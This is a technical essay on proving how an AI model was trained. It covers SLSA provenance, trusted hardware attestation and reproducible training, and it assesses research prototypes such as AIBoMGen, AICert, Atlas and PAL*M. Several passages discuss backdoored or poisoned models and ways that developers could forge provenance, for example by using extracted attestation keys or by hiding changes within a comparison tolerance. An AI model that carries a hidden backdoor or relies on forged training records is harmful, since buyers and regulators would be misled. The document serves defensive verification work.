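In October 2023, Google proposed applying SLSA to models by treating training as a build and training data as a dependency. Google wrote that "We don't need special ML extensions for SLSA", but that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. It also pointed to experimental tools for smaller models. *SLSA for Models in GitHub Actions*, a demonstration from the Sigstore project, shows how they worked. A user starts a workflow on GitHub and chooses a file format. The workflow saves a model in that format, and a level 3 generator issues provenance that anyone who downloads the model can check. Google recommended existing build services only for training that doesn't need GPUs or TPUs (Google's own accelerators), which excludes practically every large language model.

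Six months later, the Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) described the difficulties in much more detail. It stated that high SLSA levels are particularly hard to reach for models because training takes a long time, uses a lot of resources and is difficult to isolate.

A dataset's digest doesn't determine what the model sees. A compiler reads the source files it is given, but a training program often filters, mixes and repeats documents as it streams them from storage. It might skip a tenth of corpus-v3 and repeat its encyclopedia articles four times, and the digest e07a52... would be the same. To determine what the model saw, a verifier would also need the loading code, its settings, and any other model that scored documents during the run. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend treating data preparation as a separate build that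 produces a new dataset with its own provenance and a link to the original. This is practical for a collection with fixed versions, but they expect that data a live service writes continuously, such as anonymised search logs, may need a different approach.

Hashing a large dataset is practical. At 4 bytes of text per token, corpus-v3 takes up about 8 terabytes, which a program that hashes 1 gigabyte per second could process in a little over two hours. The same program would need more than 11 days for a petabyte of video, but many machines could share the work. Keeping the data unchanged is harder. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that people clean, copy and extend datasets without giving them a new version number, so "corpus-v3" may hold different files in the third week than in the first. The platform would have to lock the hashed copy or check each piece as the training program reads it.

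Then there is the length of the run. If each of the 128 accelerators sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, training takes 19 days:

8.4 × 10²² / (128 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.64 million seconds

Machines fail during the 19 days of training, and engineers restart from the latest checkpoint. When the error suddenly rises, they may also go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip a few hundred batches, or reduce the size of the updates. SLSA models a build as parameters at the start and a file at the end, which leaves two ways to record these restarts and changes. If the 19 days are a single build, level 3 doesn't allow the platform to offer a service that lets people influence the build remotely unless the provenance lists every such interaction as an external parameter. An engineer's change to a setting on day 9 would therefore have to be listed. If every restart begins a new build, a run with 12 restarts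 produces 13 provenance statements, and each after the first should list the previous checkpoint as a dependency. But the list of dependencies is best effort, so a platform could leave out the checkpoints that link the builds.

According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, training is often a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. Because restarting is expensive, many training libraries also let engineers "sideload" data or code into a running job. To reach level 3, a platform's operators have to find all these routes and either close or record them.

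A chatbot usually goes through several stages of training, and SLSA grades each build separately. A developer could fine-tune a base model of unknown origin on a level 3 platform, and the result would be a level 3 model. SLSA allows this because if every input had to reach the level first, nobody could start until the whole chain before them had finished. A verifier can trace the dependencies back stage by stage where the platform listed them, but will almost always reach something without provenance. Chaudhuri and colleagues also want provenance to cover the people who rate a model's answers during training, since a malicious rater could change the model's behaviour.

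They discuss three ways to collect the missing information. The libraries that load data and save checkpoints could log what they do, but would miss any file that a program reads without them. The company could search its low-level storage logs, which record every file access, though it is often hard to tell which model an access was for. Or the job could declare all its inputs and outputs in advance and run in a sandbox that blocks everything else. They call the sandbox ideal, but it works only if the organisation makes every team use it. Elsewhere they describe full sandboxing of training as difficult and costly. For a high SLSA level, the program that writes the provenance must also run outside the control of whoever started the training. This requires standard training programs that many teams can reuse and that support accelerators. In 2024, Google was still exploring these options.

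Signing has advanced further than provenance since then. In 2025, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommended that every training pipeline sign its models by default, with a certificate for either the developer or the training job. Neither certificate lists the training data. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) still counted models trained on restricted or poisoned data among the significant supply-chain risks of open models. In the abstract for a talk on 6 October 2026, Sun and Evans (2026), both of Dell, wrote that AI models remain outside established frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto, and named unverifiable training environments as one of the gaps. Their pipeline combines SLSA provenance with records of data processing and hardware-based checks of the environment. They reported that it detected unverified and out-of-order stages, but the abstract doesn't give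 model sizes or detection rates.

### A laboratory that is its own build platform

Better tools would solve many of these problems, but a laboratory that trains a model on its own cluster could still falsify the provenance. At level 3, the control plane protects the provenance from the platform's tenants, and such a laboratory is both tenant and platform.

For the invented model, builder.id would stand for the cluster's machines, the software that schedules jobs and writes provenance, the system that stores the signing key, the staff who administer all this, and the company that employs them. An insurer that accepts this builder.id is therefore trusting the developer. It can conclude that the developer's research team didn't forge the record, but it still can't tell whether the developer itself did, which is what it wanted to find out.

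In SLSA's definition, the attacker wants provenance that attributes a file to parameters P when different parameters, P′, produced it. Let P be training on corpus-v3 alone, and P′ training on corpus-v3 plus the answers of a competitor's model. A researcher who wants to pass off the second model as the product of P has to break into the control plane. The company's managers, however, can tell an administrator to write the record they want, and the administrator may have access to the signing key. SLSA includes administrators among the adversaries that consumers should consider when they assess a platform, but level 3 has no requirement that would stop them.

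The company's double role also affects what it has to disclose. When a tenant changes a setting during the run, level 3 requires an entry under externalParameters. If the cluster's operators make the same change as part of running the platform, the developer could classify it as an internal parameter, which is optional. On a commercial build service, the tenant and the operator are separate companies, but here the developer is both and decides which category applies.

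Level 3 can still be useful to a laboratory. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, SLSA grew out of Binary Authorization for Borg, a system that Google built so that no single employee could make an unapproved change to the software in its data centres. A laboratory has similar reasons to worry that a disloyal researcher might plant a backdoor or an intruder might replace the weights. SLSA describes use within one organisation as its easiest case, because nobody has to transfer trust across organisational boundaries. That transfer is necessary when a laboratory makes a claim about its training to an insurer or a regulator.

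Using an outside service to start the job doesn't necessarily help. SLSA's guidance on self-hosted runners covers companies that manage their builds through a service such as GitHub Actions but run them on their own machines, called runners. The requirements apply to whichever systems influence the provenance. If the runner writes the provenance, the runner alone has to meet all the requirements. If both the runner and the service contribute, both have to meet them. If the service writes the provenance and only calls the runner for individual tasks, the runner doesn't have to meet any.

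SLSA explicitly allows a level 3 build to call a remote service outside the platform's trust boundary, which could mislead a buyer of AI models. Suppose GitHub's own machines run a short script from commit 4be1d7..., the script sends the training job to the developer's cluster, and 19 days later the cluster returns a file with the digest 9c41e0... The provenance could be accurate and meet level 3, but it would establish only that the script ran and that a file came back, because the platform couldn't monitor the training. A verifier would therefore want to know which machines did the training and whether builder.id covers them. The same question arises when a laboratory rents accelerators from a cloud company but runs its own scheduling software on them, because the laboratory still writes the record.

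### What outside certification can restore

SLSA has advice for customers of commercial vendors, who have to judge how trustworthy a vendor's claims are when a closed-source product has no public repository to compare it with. They can prefer vendors that support their claims with evidence, write SLSA into the contract, or require a certificate from an independent auditor. A laboratory could cite such an audit in reply to the argument about its double role.

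Chainguard, a software company, has already done this. It sells container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run, and builds them on its own platform. Its 2026 announcement, *Proven, not promised*, reports that the audit firm Coalfire assessed the platform and found that it met level 3. Coalfire examined how the company isolates builds, approves changes, generates provenance and protects its signing material. Customers now have an outside assessment as well as the company's own description of its system, but they learn the result from Chainguard, which uses it in its marketing.

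A similar audit of a training cluster could be very useful. Kooi (2023) explains in *SLSA Conformance* that many of the requirements for a platform are impractical to record in each product's provenance, so someone has to check them separately. SLSA's questions for assessors cover how many employees have privileged access, whether a second person has to approve what they do, and whether the control plane issues no provenance for some builds. A laboratory that answers them well would need several employees to cooperate in a forgery, and each is a potential whistleblower. The audit raises p, the probability of exposure, in the earlier inequality p × L > G.

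This restores only some of the separation. Level 3 was written with tenants in mind, so a laboratory can pass an audit honestly even though its managers could order a false entry. To satisfy a buyer who doubts the laboratory itself, the auditor would also have to test the controls on administrators or keep the signing key outside the company. An audit also describes the system at only one time. Platforms are supposed to renew their SLSA certification regularly, but the developer controls the cluster between audits, and a 19-day run may fall entirely between two of them.

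The buyer also has to rely on the auditor's judgement and may not see the evidence. Under SLSA, companies that certify themselves should publish their evidence, but those that submit it to an outside auditor don't have to. Chainguard points out that SLSA has no universal certification programme, so two level 3 certificates may be based on quite different examinations. Verifiers can act on such doubts because they keep their own list of accepted platforms, with the highest level they trust each one to meet. They may treat a platform that claims level 3 as level 2.

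### The proposed level 4

The first draft of SLSA had a fourth level, which version 1.0 dropped and a future version may bring back in some form. Builds at that level had to be hermetic, roughly meaning they ran without network access and used no undeclared inputs. The provenance had to list all dependencies, each fixed to an exact version. Builds also had to be reproducible, if possible, so that other platforms could repeat them and compare the results. The original table of requirements also barred tenants from setting parameters.

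For the invented model, these rules would fill the largest gap in level 3. The control plane would mount a locked copy of corpus-v3, check it against e07a52..., and cut the cluster off from every other source of data and weights. As long as the platform worked correctly, running the job this way would ensure that training used nothing else. The accelerators would need to exchange data constantly, so the boundary would have to enclose the whole cluster. This is close to the sandbox that Chaudhuri and colleagues consider ideal but costly. Level 4 would also prevent engineers from adjusting a run partway through, and many would be reluctant to give that up because a failed run wastes weeks of computing time.

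Two other proposals deal with the platform itself. A possible track for platform operations would require companies to approve, log and audit all physical and remote access to the platform and its keys. A draft track for build environments would require platforms to hash the system image that a build starts from and the program that runs the tenant's steps. Both would make it harder for an administrator to interfere unnoticed. But if the laboratory keeps the access logs and computes the hashes, a buyer still depends on its honesty. To remove that dependence, someone else has to repeat the build on an independent platform or observe the training as it happens, as the research prototypes AIBoMGen and Atlas do.

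## Can a neutral platform or secure hardware witness the training?

A laboratory that owns its training cluster can falsify the provenance record because it controls both the run and the signing key. Several research prototypes put the key outside the laboratory's control. In some, an independent organisation runs the training job on its own computers and signs a record of it. In others, the processor signs a record of which program it ran, using a key that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to access. The signature then no longer depends on the laboratory's honesty, but the verifier has to trust the organisation or processor that signed the record and know how much of the training it could monitor.

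### A platform that does the training

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) describe a proof-of-concept training platform that they built at Ghent University and designed for a neutral party to operate. They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

A developer submits a job through a web interface, uploading a model, a dataset and settings such as the number of passes over the data. A scheduler assigns the job to a worker, which downloads the files and trains the model in a container, an isolated software environment with few privileges. The developer can't log in to the worker or send it a program. After training, the worker records a SHA-256 digest of every input and output in a signed in-toto link. It then generates a bill of materials, which also covers the settings, the software in the container and the results of a scan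 for known vulnerabilities. The worker signs the bill of materials with the platform's key and stores everything where the developer can read but not change it. A verifier can upload the bill of materials to have its signature and the link checked, or upload a single file to compare its digest with the recorded one.

With the standard in-toto tool, the person carrying out a step chooses which files to list. Here, the platform lists the files and creates a record for every job.

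This only works if developers can't run their own code on the worker. Such code could download a second dataset, falsify the record or prevent the worker from writing one. Vandendriessche and colleagues therefore accept only workflows they have checked in advance. So far, these cover classification and regression on tables and images, using Google's TensorFlow library. An uploaded model can also contain arbitrary code, because the file format of Keras, TensorFlow's companion library, allows it in the model's layers. The platform loads these files in a safe mode, but the researchers acknowledge that someone may find a way around it.

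This restriction lets the platform support the claim that the training run it carried out used only what the developer uploaded. SLSA level 3, by contrast, lets a tenant's program fetch files that never appear in the list of dependencies. However, a developer may upload a model it has already trained as the starting weights, and the record will contain that model's digest but not its history.

A large laboratory would find the restriction hard to accept. Its engineers change the training code all the time, and the operator would have to examine every version before using it. The developer of the hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model would also have to hand over 8 terabytes of text and let the operator run 128 accelerators for 19 days. The operator could read the text and copy the finished weights.

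The measured overhead is small. Vandendriessche and colleagues ran jobs with 5 to 100 passes over the data on a computer with a consumer graphics card. Training took between 13 and 231 seconds on average, and creating the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds regardless of job length. These figures are weak evidence of the overhead for a language model, but hashing even corpus-v3 would take only about two hours.

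The evidence on tampering is thinner than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, evaluations show that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all files. The body of the paper analyses possible attacks and countermeasures, but it doesn't report how many attacks the researchers tried or how many the platform caught. The claim is still plausible for files altered after the worker has signed the record, because the digests would no longer match. But an attacker who breaks out of the container or steals the platform's signing key could produce a false record that passes every check. The researchers acknowledge both risks and also say that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would go undetected.

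The platform operator could falsify records too. It has less reason to do so than a developer who wants to win a contract, but a verifier has to trust that the operator is independent.

### Measured boot and AICert

Special hardware can reduce the need to trust whoever operates the machine. For example, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a secure component that records the software a computer starts. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains how the company uses TPMs to certify AI models.

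When the computer starts, it hashes each piece of software, from the firmware to the operating system, and passes the digest to the TPM. The TPM stores the results in registers. Software can't simply write the value it wants into one of the registers used for this. It can only add another digest, from which the TPM computes a new value:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins the two values. The final value depends on every digest and their order. If someone has replaced the operating system, the register ends up with a different value, and nothing that loads later can restore the expected one. This procedure is called measured boot. On request, the TPM signs its register values with a key held in the module, producing a "quote". In remote attestation, a distant verifier compares the quote with known values to tell which software the machine started.

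Mithril Security's tool AICert extends the list of measurements to training. According to the company's *AICert tech overview*, the tool sets up a virtual machine at a cloud provider with a fixed set of software, hashes the base model and other inputs into one register, and fine-tunes the model with the open-source program Axolotl. It then hashes the new weights into another register and requests a quote. AICert can check the software automatically because Mithril Security publishes it and the correct values are known, but users have to check the input hashes on their own.

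Millet writes in *AICert v1.0*, the company's announcement of the tool, that AI providers can finally prove that they didn't train a model on copyrighted, biased or non-consensual personal data. According to the company's technical overview, however, AICert can certify only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, and someone has to examine the code and the data separately. The overview is correct, because a digest doesn't show whether a file is under copyright, and the certificate doesn't cover the training of the base model.

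AICert also depends on the cloud provider, which runs the machine and supplies its virtual TPM. Mithril Security lists the provider as a trusted party. The certificate includes the amount of computation, but that figure comes from the training software, not from a meter in the chip.

### How a processor ties its report to a training run

A TPM quote shows which software a machine started, but it doesn't stop the machine's operator from reading or changing the memory later. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent this. The processor isolates and encrypts part of the memory so that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read it or alter it undetected. Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, which can run ordinary software.

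Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, use TDX to produce signed reports about training. Before the protected virtual machine starts, Intel's TDX software hashes its contents. A program inside the machine then loads the dataset and settings, trains the model, and computes digests of everything that went in and came out. It writes these into a part of the report that programs can fill in themselves:

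report data = operation ‖ challenge ‖ input digests ‖ output digests

The operation might be "training" or "fine-tuning". Whoever requests the report chooses the challenge, a value that prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The processor combines the report data with the hash of the virtual machine and protects both with a secret code. A special Intel enclave checks this code and signs the result with a key that Intel has certified. If a GPU did some of the work, the report must also include the GPU's own signed report.

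The processor reports whatever digests the program gives it and has no information about what they refer to. A verifier can rely on them only because the report also identifies the program, and someone has examined that program and found that it hashes the data it actually trains on. So a developer can use its own training code in a TEE, which the Ghent platform doesn't allow, but only if the verifier, or someone the verifier trusts, has reviewed that code.

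*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system by some of the same researchers, makes this review explicit by proposing that an endorser certify which enclaves may attest to which properties. Its training enclave, built with SGX, signs digests of the dataset, the settings and the finished model. In tests on six models with between 12,000 and 15 million parameters, hashing and signing added at most 0.32 per cent to the running time of training inside an enclave. That figure excludes any slowdown from the enclave itself. Laminator also ran only on ordinary processors, without GPUs. Its longest run took 59 hours for a model with 2 million parameters, and the invented model has 3,500 times as many.

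### Atlas and the chain of records

A report covers only one run, but a finished model usually goes through data preparation, training, fine-tuning and testing, often at different companies. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a system from Intel Labs that links these stages.

Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the company renting out the training computers, the hub distributing the model and the model's developer may each be dishonest, and that they may work together. A developer might, for instance, leave a dataset off the list to evade regulation. The researchers do trust the hardware, the operators of the transparency log, the verifiers and the model's users. They exclude physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from things like timing.

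In Atlas, a monitoring program runs beside each job and hashes the files that enter and leave it. The job runs inside a TDX virtual machine. When the job finishes, the program signs a record of the files and the software environment, using a key generated in the TEE, and submits it to a transparency log. The record contains the hashes of the records for the job's inputs, so a verifier can follow the links from a finished model back to its base model and datasets. The verifier first checks the signatures and compares the files with known good values. It then checks whether each job ran as expected, and traces the links as far back as its policy requires.

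Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two fine-tuning tasks. In one, they adapted BERT, a language model from 2018, and tracked it from its existing weights to deployment. In the other, they used Intel Xeon processors to fine-tune versions of the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, based on two existing language models. Atlas lengthened training by less than 8 per cent in every test, mainly because generating the records took time. They call these results preliminary and plan more extensive measurements. Their security analysis explains how the design should stop each attacker, but they don't report trying any attacks on the prototype.

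Chantasantitam and colleagues identify two gaps in Atlas. It leaves the GPU outside the protected environment, so an attacker could interfere with the hardware that does most of the arithmetic in a large training run. It also hashes whole files, so someone could change the data on disk after Atlas hashes a file but before the training program reads it. Spoczynski and colleagues also mention the limited support for attesting GPUs, and expect newer hardware to help.

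### Datasets that don't fit in protected memory

The delay between hashing data and reading it matters most for large datasets. A program can load a small dataset into protected memory, hash it once and then use it safely. Corpus-v3 is too large for this, so the program has to fetch records in random order throughout the run from a disk that the machine's operator controls.

Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this by hashing each record at the moment the program uses it. An ordinary hash of the whole sequence would change with every shuffle, and the verifier couldn't compare it with a published value. They use a multiset hash instead, which gives the same result in any order. For a single pass over n records, it is:

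digest = h(r₁ ‖ 1) × h(r₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(rₙ ‖ n)

The program joins each record r to its number in the dataset, and the function h converts the result into a large number. The program multiplies these large numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same whatever order the numbers are multiplied in, but it changes if the operator alters a record or supplies record 7 when the program asked for record 9.

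This digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest (e07a52...) in the developer's attestation, so the researchers include a separate operation that reads the dataset, computes both digests, and attests that they belong to the same data.

They tested the system on a server with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a large collection of novels took 425 minutes instead of 401, or 5.9 per cent longer. Fine-tuning three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3 per cent longer. The slowdown was proportionally much greater for light work such as preparing a dataset, which took 60 per cent longer, because each record needs about the same hashing time whatever the task. As with Laminator, these increases are relative to the same work already running in a TEE.

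In the GPT-2 run, hashing took 2.44 milliseconds per record of 1,024 tokens. At this rate, one worker process would need about 55 days to hash corpus-v3:

(2 × 10¹² / 1,024) × 0.00244 ≈ 4.8 million seconds

Many processes could share the work, because each can compute part of the product and a final multiplication combines the parts. Faster hashing may also help. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes on the GPU and reports speeds up to 180 times those of its CPU baseline for datasets. One of its hashes can also combine records in any order. Sentry is designed to check signed files as they load, so it doesn't attest to training by itself.

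### From one GPU to a cluster

A 2-trillion-token training run needs many GPUs, and they have to exchange data constantly. This is where protection becomes expensive.

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a trusted execution environment (TEE) to be sold on a large scale. The H100 encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but not the GPU's memory or NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs. H100s therefore have to send data through the host computer to communicate securely with each other. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and NVLink.

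*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) examines a common way of dividing training among GPUs, in which each GPU processes a share of every batch and then they all combine their results. The GPUs had to encrypt and check many small messages at every step. Sending fewer, larger messages greatly reduced the overhead but didn't eliminate it.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports much better results from June 2026. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran each job with and without protection on a single server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. The table shows the running time with protection as a multiple of the time without it.

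| GPUs | Training job | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Four, 2025 study | Average of all benchmarks | 8.68 times |
| Four, 2025 study | GPT-2-XL | 41.6 times |
| Four, 2025 study | GPT-2-XL with larger messages | 3.03 times |
| Eight B200s, 2026 | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 times |
| Eight B200s, 2026 | 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit numbers | 1.24 times |
| Eight B200s, 2026 | 43-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 1.11 times |

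The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the new hardware. In the Blackwell tests, encrypted communication between the GPUs caused the whole slowdown, and the arithmetic inside each GPU was unaffected.

An extra 13 per cent would add about two and a half days to the invented developer's 19-day run. That might be acceptable for a model that brings in a large contract. But 128 accelerators would fill 16 servers of this kind, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure communication between servers. They explain that it could be slow because NVIDIA's protected mode stops network cards from reading a GPU's memory directly, as they normally can in a training cluster. The data has to travel through the processors of both servers instead, and the encrypted connection between each GPU and its processor carries only about 10 gigabytes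 per second.

At two bytes per weight, the corrections that the servers exchange for a 7-billion-parameter model total 14 gigabytes per step. One GPU's connection would need about 1.4 seconds to carry them once, while a full step of the 19-day run takes about 3.3 seconds. The eight GPUs in a server could divide the load, so the delay may be tolerable, but someone would have to measure it on a real cluster. An emerging standard called TDISP could eventually bring network cards into the protected environment and allow direct transfers again, but in June 2026 the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

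Training on a cluster also complicates verification, because each server would issue its own report and the verifier would have to establish that the reports together describe a single run. Chantasantitam and colleagues think their multiset hash could combine the servers' shares of the dataset, but they leave corrupted servers, and proofs of distributed training in general, to future work.

### What a hardware report proves

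If the hardware works as intended, a report proves that a program with a particular hash ran on inputs with particular digests and produced an output with a particular digest. This would be a major improvement for the invented developer because it would connect the corpus, e07a52..., to the weights, 9c41e0..., which the developer's own signature couldn't do.

The report can even support the two completeness claims, depending on the program. Suppose buyers can examine the code and see that it draws the starting weights from a random-number generator, reads only the listed dataset and runs all 500,000 steps. A report on that program is then good evidence that the model began from random weights and that training used nothing else. If nobody examines the code, the program could copy out finished weights disguised as a dataset, and the report would be equally valid.

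The claim about random weights also requires reports that go back to the first step. Each report after a restart would list a checkpoint as an input. If the developer withholds the first report, the remaining ones still fit together, but they begin with a checkpoint of unknown history. The same problem affects every model fine-tuned from an existing one. AICert and both of Atlas's case studies start from weights that other people trained without such observation. A hidden backdoor in those weights could survive the fine-tuning, even though the report would describe the fine-tuning correctly.

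The digests in a report don't reveal what the data contains, but a TEE can also run a program that examines it. Duddu and colleagues had an enclave calculate the proportions of different races and sexes in a dataset and sign the results, and they say they can attest any property that can be expressed in Python. A developer could run a published filter for medical records in the same way and get a report that the filter found none in the corpus. Buyers wouldn't need to see the corpus, and they could test the filter on other documents to find out how many records it misses.

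No program can determine from the files alone where the data came from or whether the people who wrote it gave permission. For these claims, Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outside organisations, and the verifier has to decide whether to trust each one.

### Who holds the machine?

A verifier who accepts a hardware report trusts the chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA, to have designed the chips correctly, to protect their own keys, and never to certify a key for fake hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this dependence, but they require far more computation.

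The verifier must also consider who physically possesses the machine. TEEs suit a customer who rents a cloud provider's computer and wants to keep the provider out of its data. The provider risks its reputation if it attacks its own hardware. But a laboratory making a claim about training may own the hardware that is supposed to provide evidence for that claim, and it can try to tamper with it in private for as long as it likes.

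In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from server hardware that they physically held. A developer with such a key could write e07a52... and 9c41e0... into a report on an ordinary computer and sign it, without doing the training the report describes. The signature would lead back to the chip maker's genuine certificate, so the verifier couldn't tell the report from a real one.

The chip makers responded that their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access. Spoczynski et al. and Chantasantitam et al. also exclude physical attacks. Chantasantitam et al. proved their protocol secure with a tool called Tamarin, but the proof depends on that exclusion. Duddu et al. acknowledge that a leaked key can undermine attestation, and leave the platform's maker to prevent leaks. These limits are reasonable if a cloud company with no interest in the outcome owns the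 servers. If the developer owns them, the limits exclude the attacker that a buyer or regulator has most reason to worry about, which is the developer itself.

Combining a neutral platform with secure hardware would help. A neutral organisation could keep the servers in its own building, and the developer could train its model on them inside a TEE. The memory encryption would make it harder for the organisation to read the corpus, and the developer wouldn't have the physical access it needs to extract a key. The verifier would have to accept reports only from those machines, because otherwise the developer could buy a similar server, extract its key and use it to sign a false report. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding TEEs to their platform later, partly so that developers can run more of their own code.

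## Can an outsider repeat the training and compare?

A neutral platform or a secure chip has to be in place before training starts. An outsider who arrives later can try to repeat the run, as people already do with software builds. A build is reproducible if the same inputs always give the same output, bit for bit. Anyone with the source code can then build the program on their own computer and compare its digest with that of the released file.

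Under SLSA, a build is "verified reproducible" when two or more independent platforms corroborate its provenance this way, which is one way to meet all SLSA build levels. At level 2, a platform may write and sign the provenance during a later rebuild. For the invented 7-billion-parameter model, an auditor could train on corpus-v3 again, obtain a file with the digest 9c41e0..., and sign provenance written without the developer's involvement.

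SLSA doesn't require such rebuilds, and its reasons apply to models too. A rebuild doesn't detect malicious inputs, such as a poisoned corpus. If rebuilders all run the same flawed software, one attack may compromise them all. Owners of closed-source software would have to show their code to several outsiders, which SLSA considers unacceptable in many cases, and AI developers would have to hand over their data as well. Some builds are also hard to make reproducible, including the training of a large model.

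### Why honest runs give different weights

Computers store most of the numbers in training in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of the rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. On a computer that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

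Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, show how the order of addition can change a result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in that order gives about 23.382814, while adding 0.2 before the longer number gives 23.3828125. The two sums differ by only about two millionths, but when they are rounded to 16 bits, the first rounds up to 23.390625 and the second rounds down to 23.375, which makes the gap 8,192 times as large.

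A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads. The order of the additions depends on the GPU's design, which program the software picks for each operation, how the developer divides the run among GPUs, and sometimes which thread finishes first. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other reasons a repeated run can differ. Some processors round once when they compute a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different processors also generate different random numbers from the same seed, and ordinary data-loading software may change the order of the batches when the number of GPUs changes.

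A small difference between two runs carries over from step to step and can grow. If their weights differed by one part in 10 million and each step widened the gap by 1 per cent, the difference would be as large as the weights after about 1,620 steps. The growth isn't this regular in practice, but it can be fast. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, using 4-bit arithmetic, the same starting weights and the same batches. With the chip makers' standard routines, the training error differed between the two types of GPU from the first step. On web text, the median difference was 0.75 per cent and the largest was 13.34 per cent.

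The auditor's digest would therefore not match even if both parties were honest. The auditor could accept weights that are close, but then a dishonest developer could hide changes within the tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers forged training records that verifiers checked by comparing weights approximately.

### Making training repeatable

Repeating a run on identical equipment is the easier goal. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode that uses only operations with repeatable results and stops with an error where none exists. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. The same paper reports that DeepSeek-V4, a recent large language model, has a fully deterministic training system. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep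 Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that PyTorch's general deterministic setting causes a slowdown of 20 to 30 per cent, but that replacing one troublesome operation cut this to about 1 per cent for a small medical model.

An outsider rarely has the same GPUs in the same arrangement. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses part of this problem by trying to reproduce the matrix arithmetic of particular NVIDIA GPUs exactly on ordinary processors. Other researchers have changed the training itself so that different machines produce the same results.

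Srivastava and colleagues train in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Results from two GPUs usually differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit value, which the rounding removes. Occasionally the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the developer logs which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. The auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step for GPT-2, a small language model. However, the developer can't tell in advance which entries the auditor will need, so its log has to cover every layer's output. The log took up at least 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. At that rate, training on 2 trillion tokens would need a log of more than 70 petabytes, and a larger model would need more.

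The log also lets a dishonest developer try different rounding decisions and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for the developer to plant a backdoor of its choice, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the log by making every GPU add numbers in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can still compute many entries at once while adding the terms of each in a fixed order. The paper's library of such operations, RepOps, worked only on single GPUs and in 32-bit arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues at the same company, Gensyn, later extended it to clusters and used it to train OPEN-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter language model.

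Rhyner and colleagues make the order of addition irrelevant. Their 4-bit numbers have so few digits that a 32-bit running total can often hold the whole sum without rounding, and a sum without rounding is the same in any order. In a test on web text, 99.2 per cent of matrix multiplication results needed no rounding. The software checks, with little computation, whether a result is certain to be exact, and recomputes it if not.

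The table gives running times as multiples of those for ordinary training.

| Work | Models | Running time | Extra storage | Exact match on different chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-50 (23 million parameters, images), GPT-2 (117 million, fine-tuning) | 1.2–1.4 for the developer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor | 91–96 MB per step for ResNet-50, 18–20 MB for GPT-2 | Yes, on three types of NVIDIA GPU |
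| Arun and colleagues | DistilBERT (66 million), Llama-1B, Llama-8B (fine-tuning) | 1.7–4.7 for training, 2.3 for fine-tuning | Checkpoints for disputes | Designed for it, but the published tests measure speed |
| Donaghy and colleagues | OPEN-1B (1.61 billion), 400 billion tokens | 5.2–6.8 | A digest for every step, a checkpoint every 100 steps | Designed for ordinary processors and for NVIDIA and Apple GPUs |
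| Rhyner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 200 steps from existing weights | 1.1–1.8 | No rounding log | Yes, on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs |

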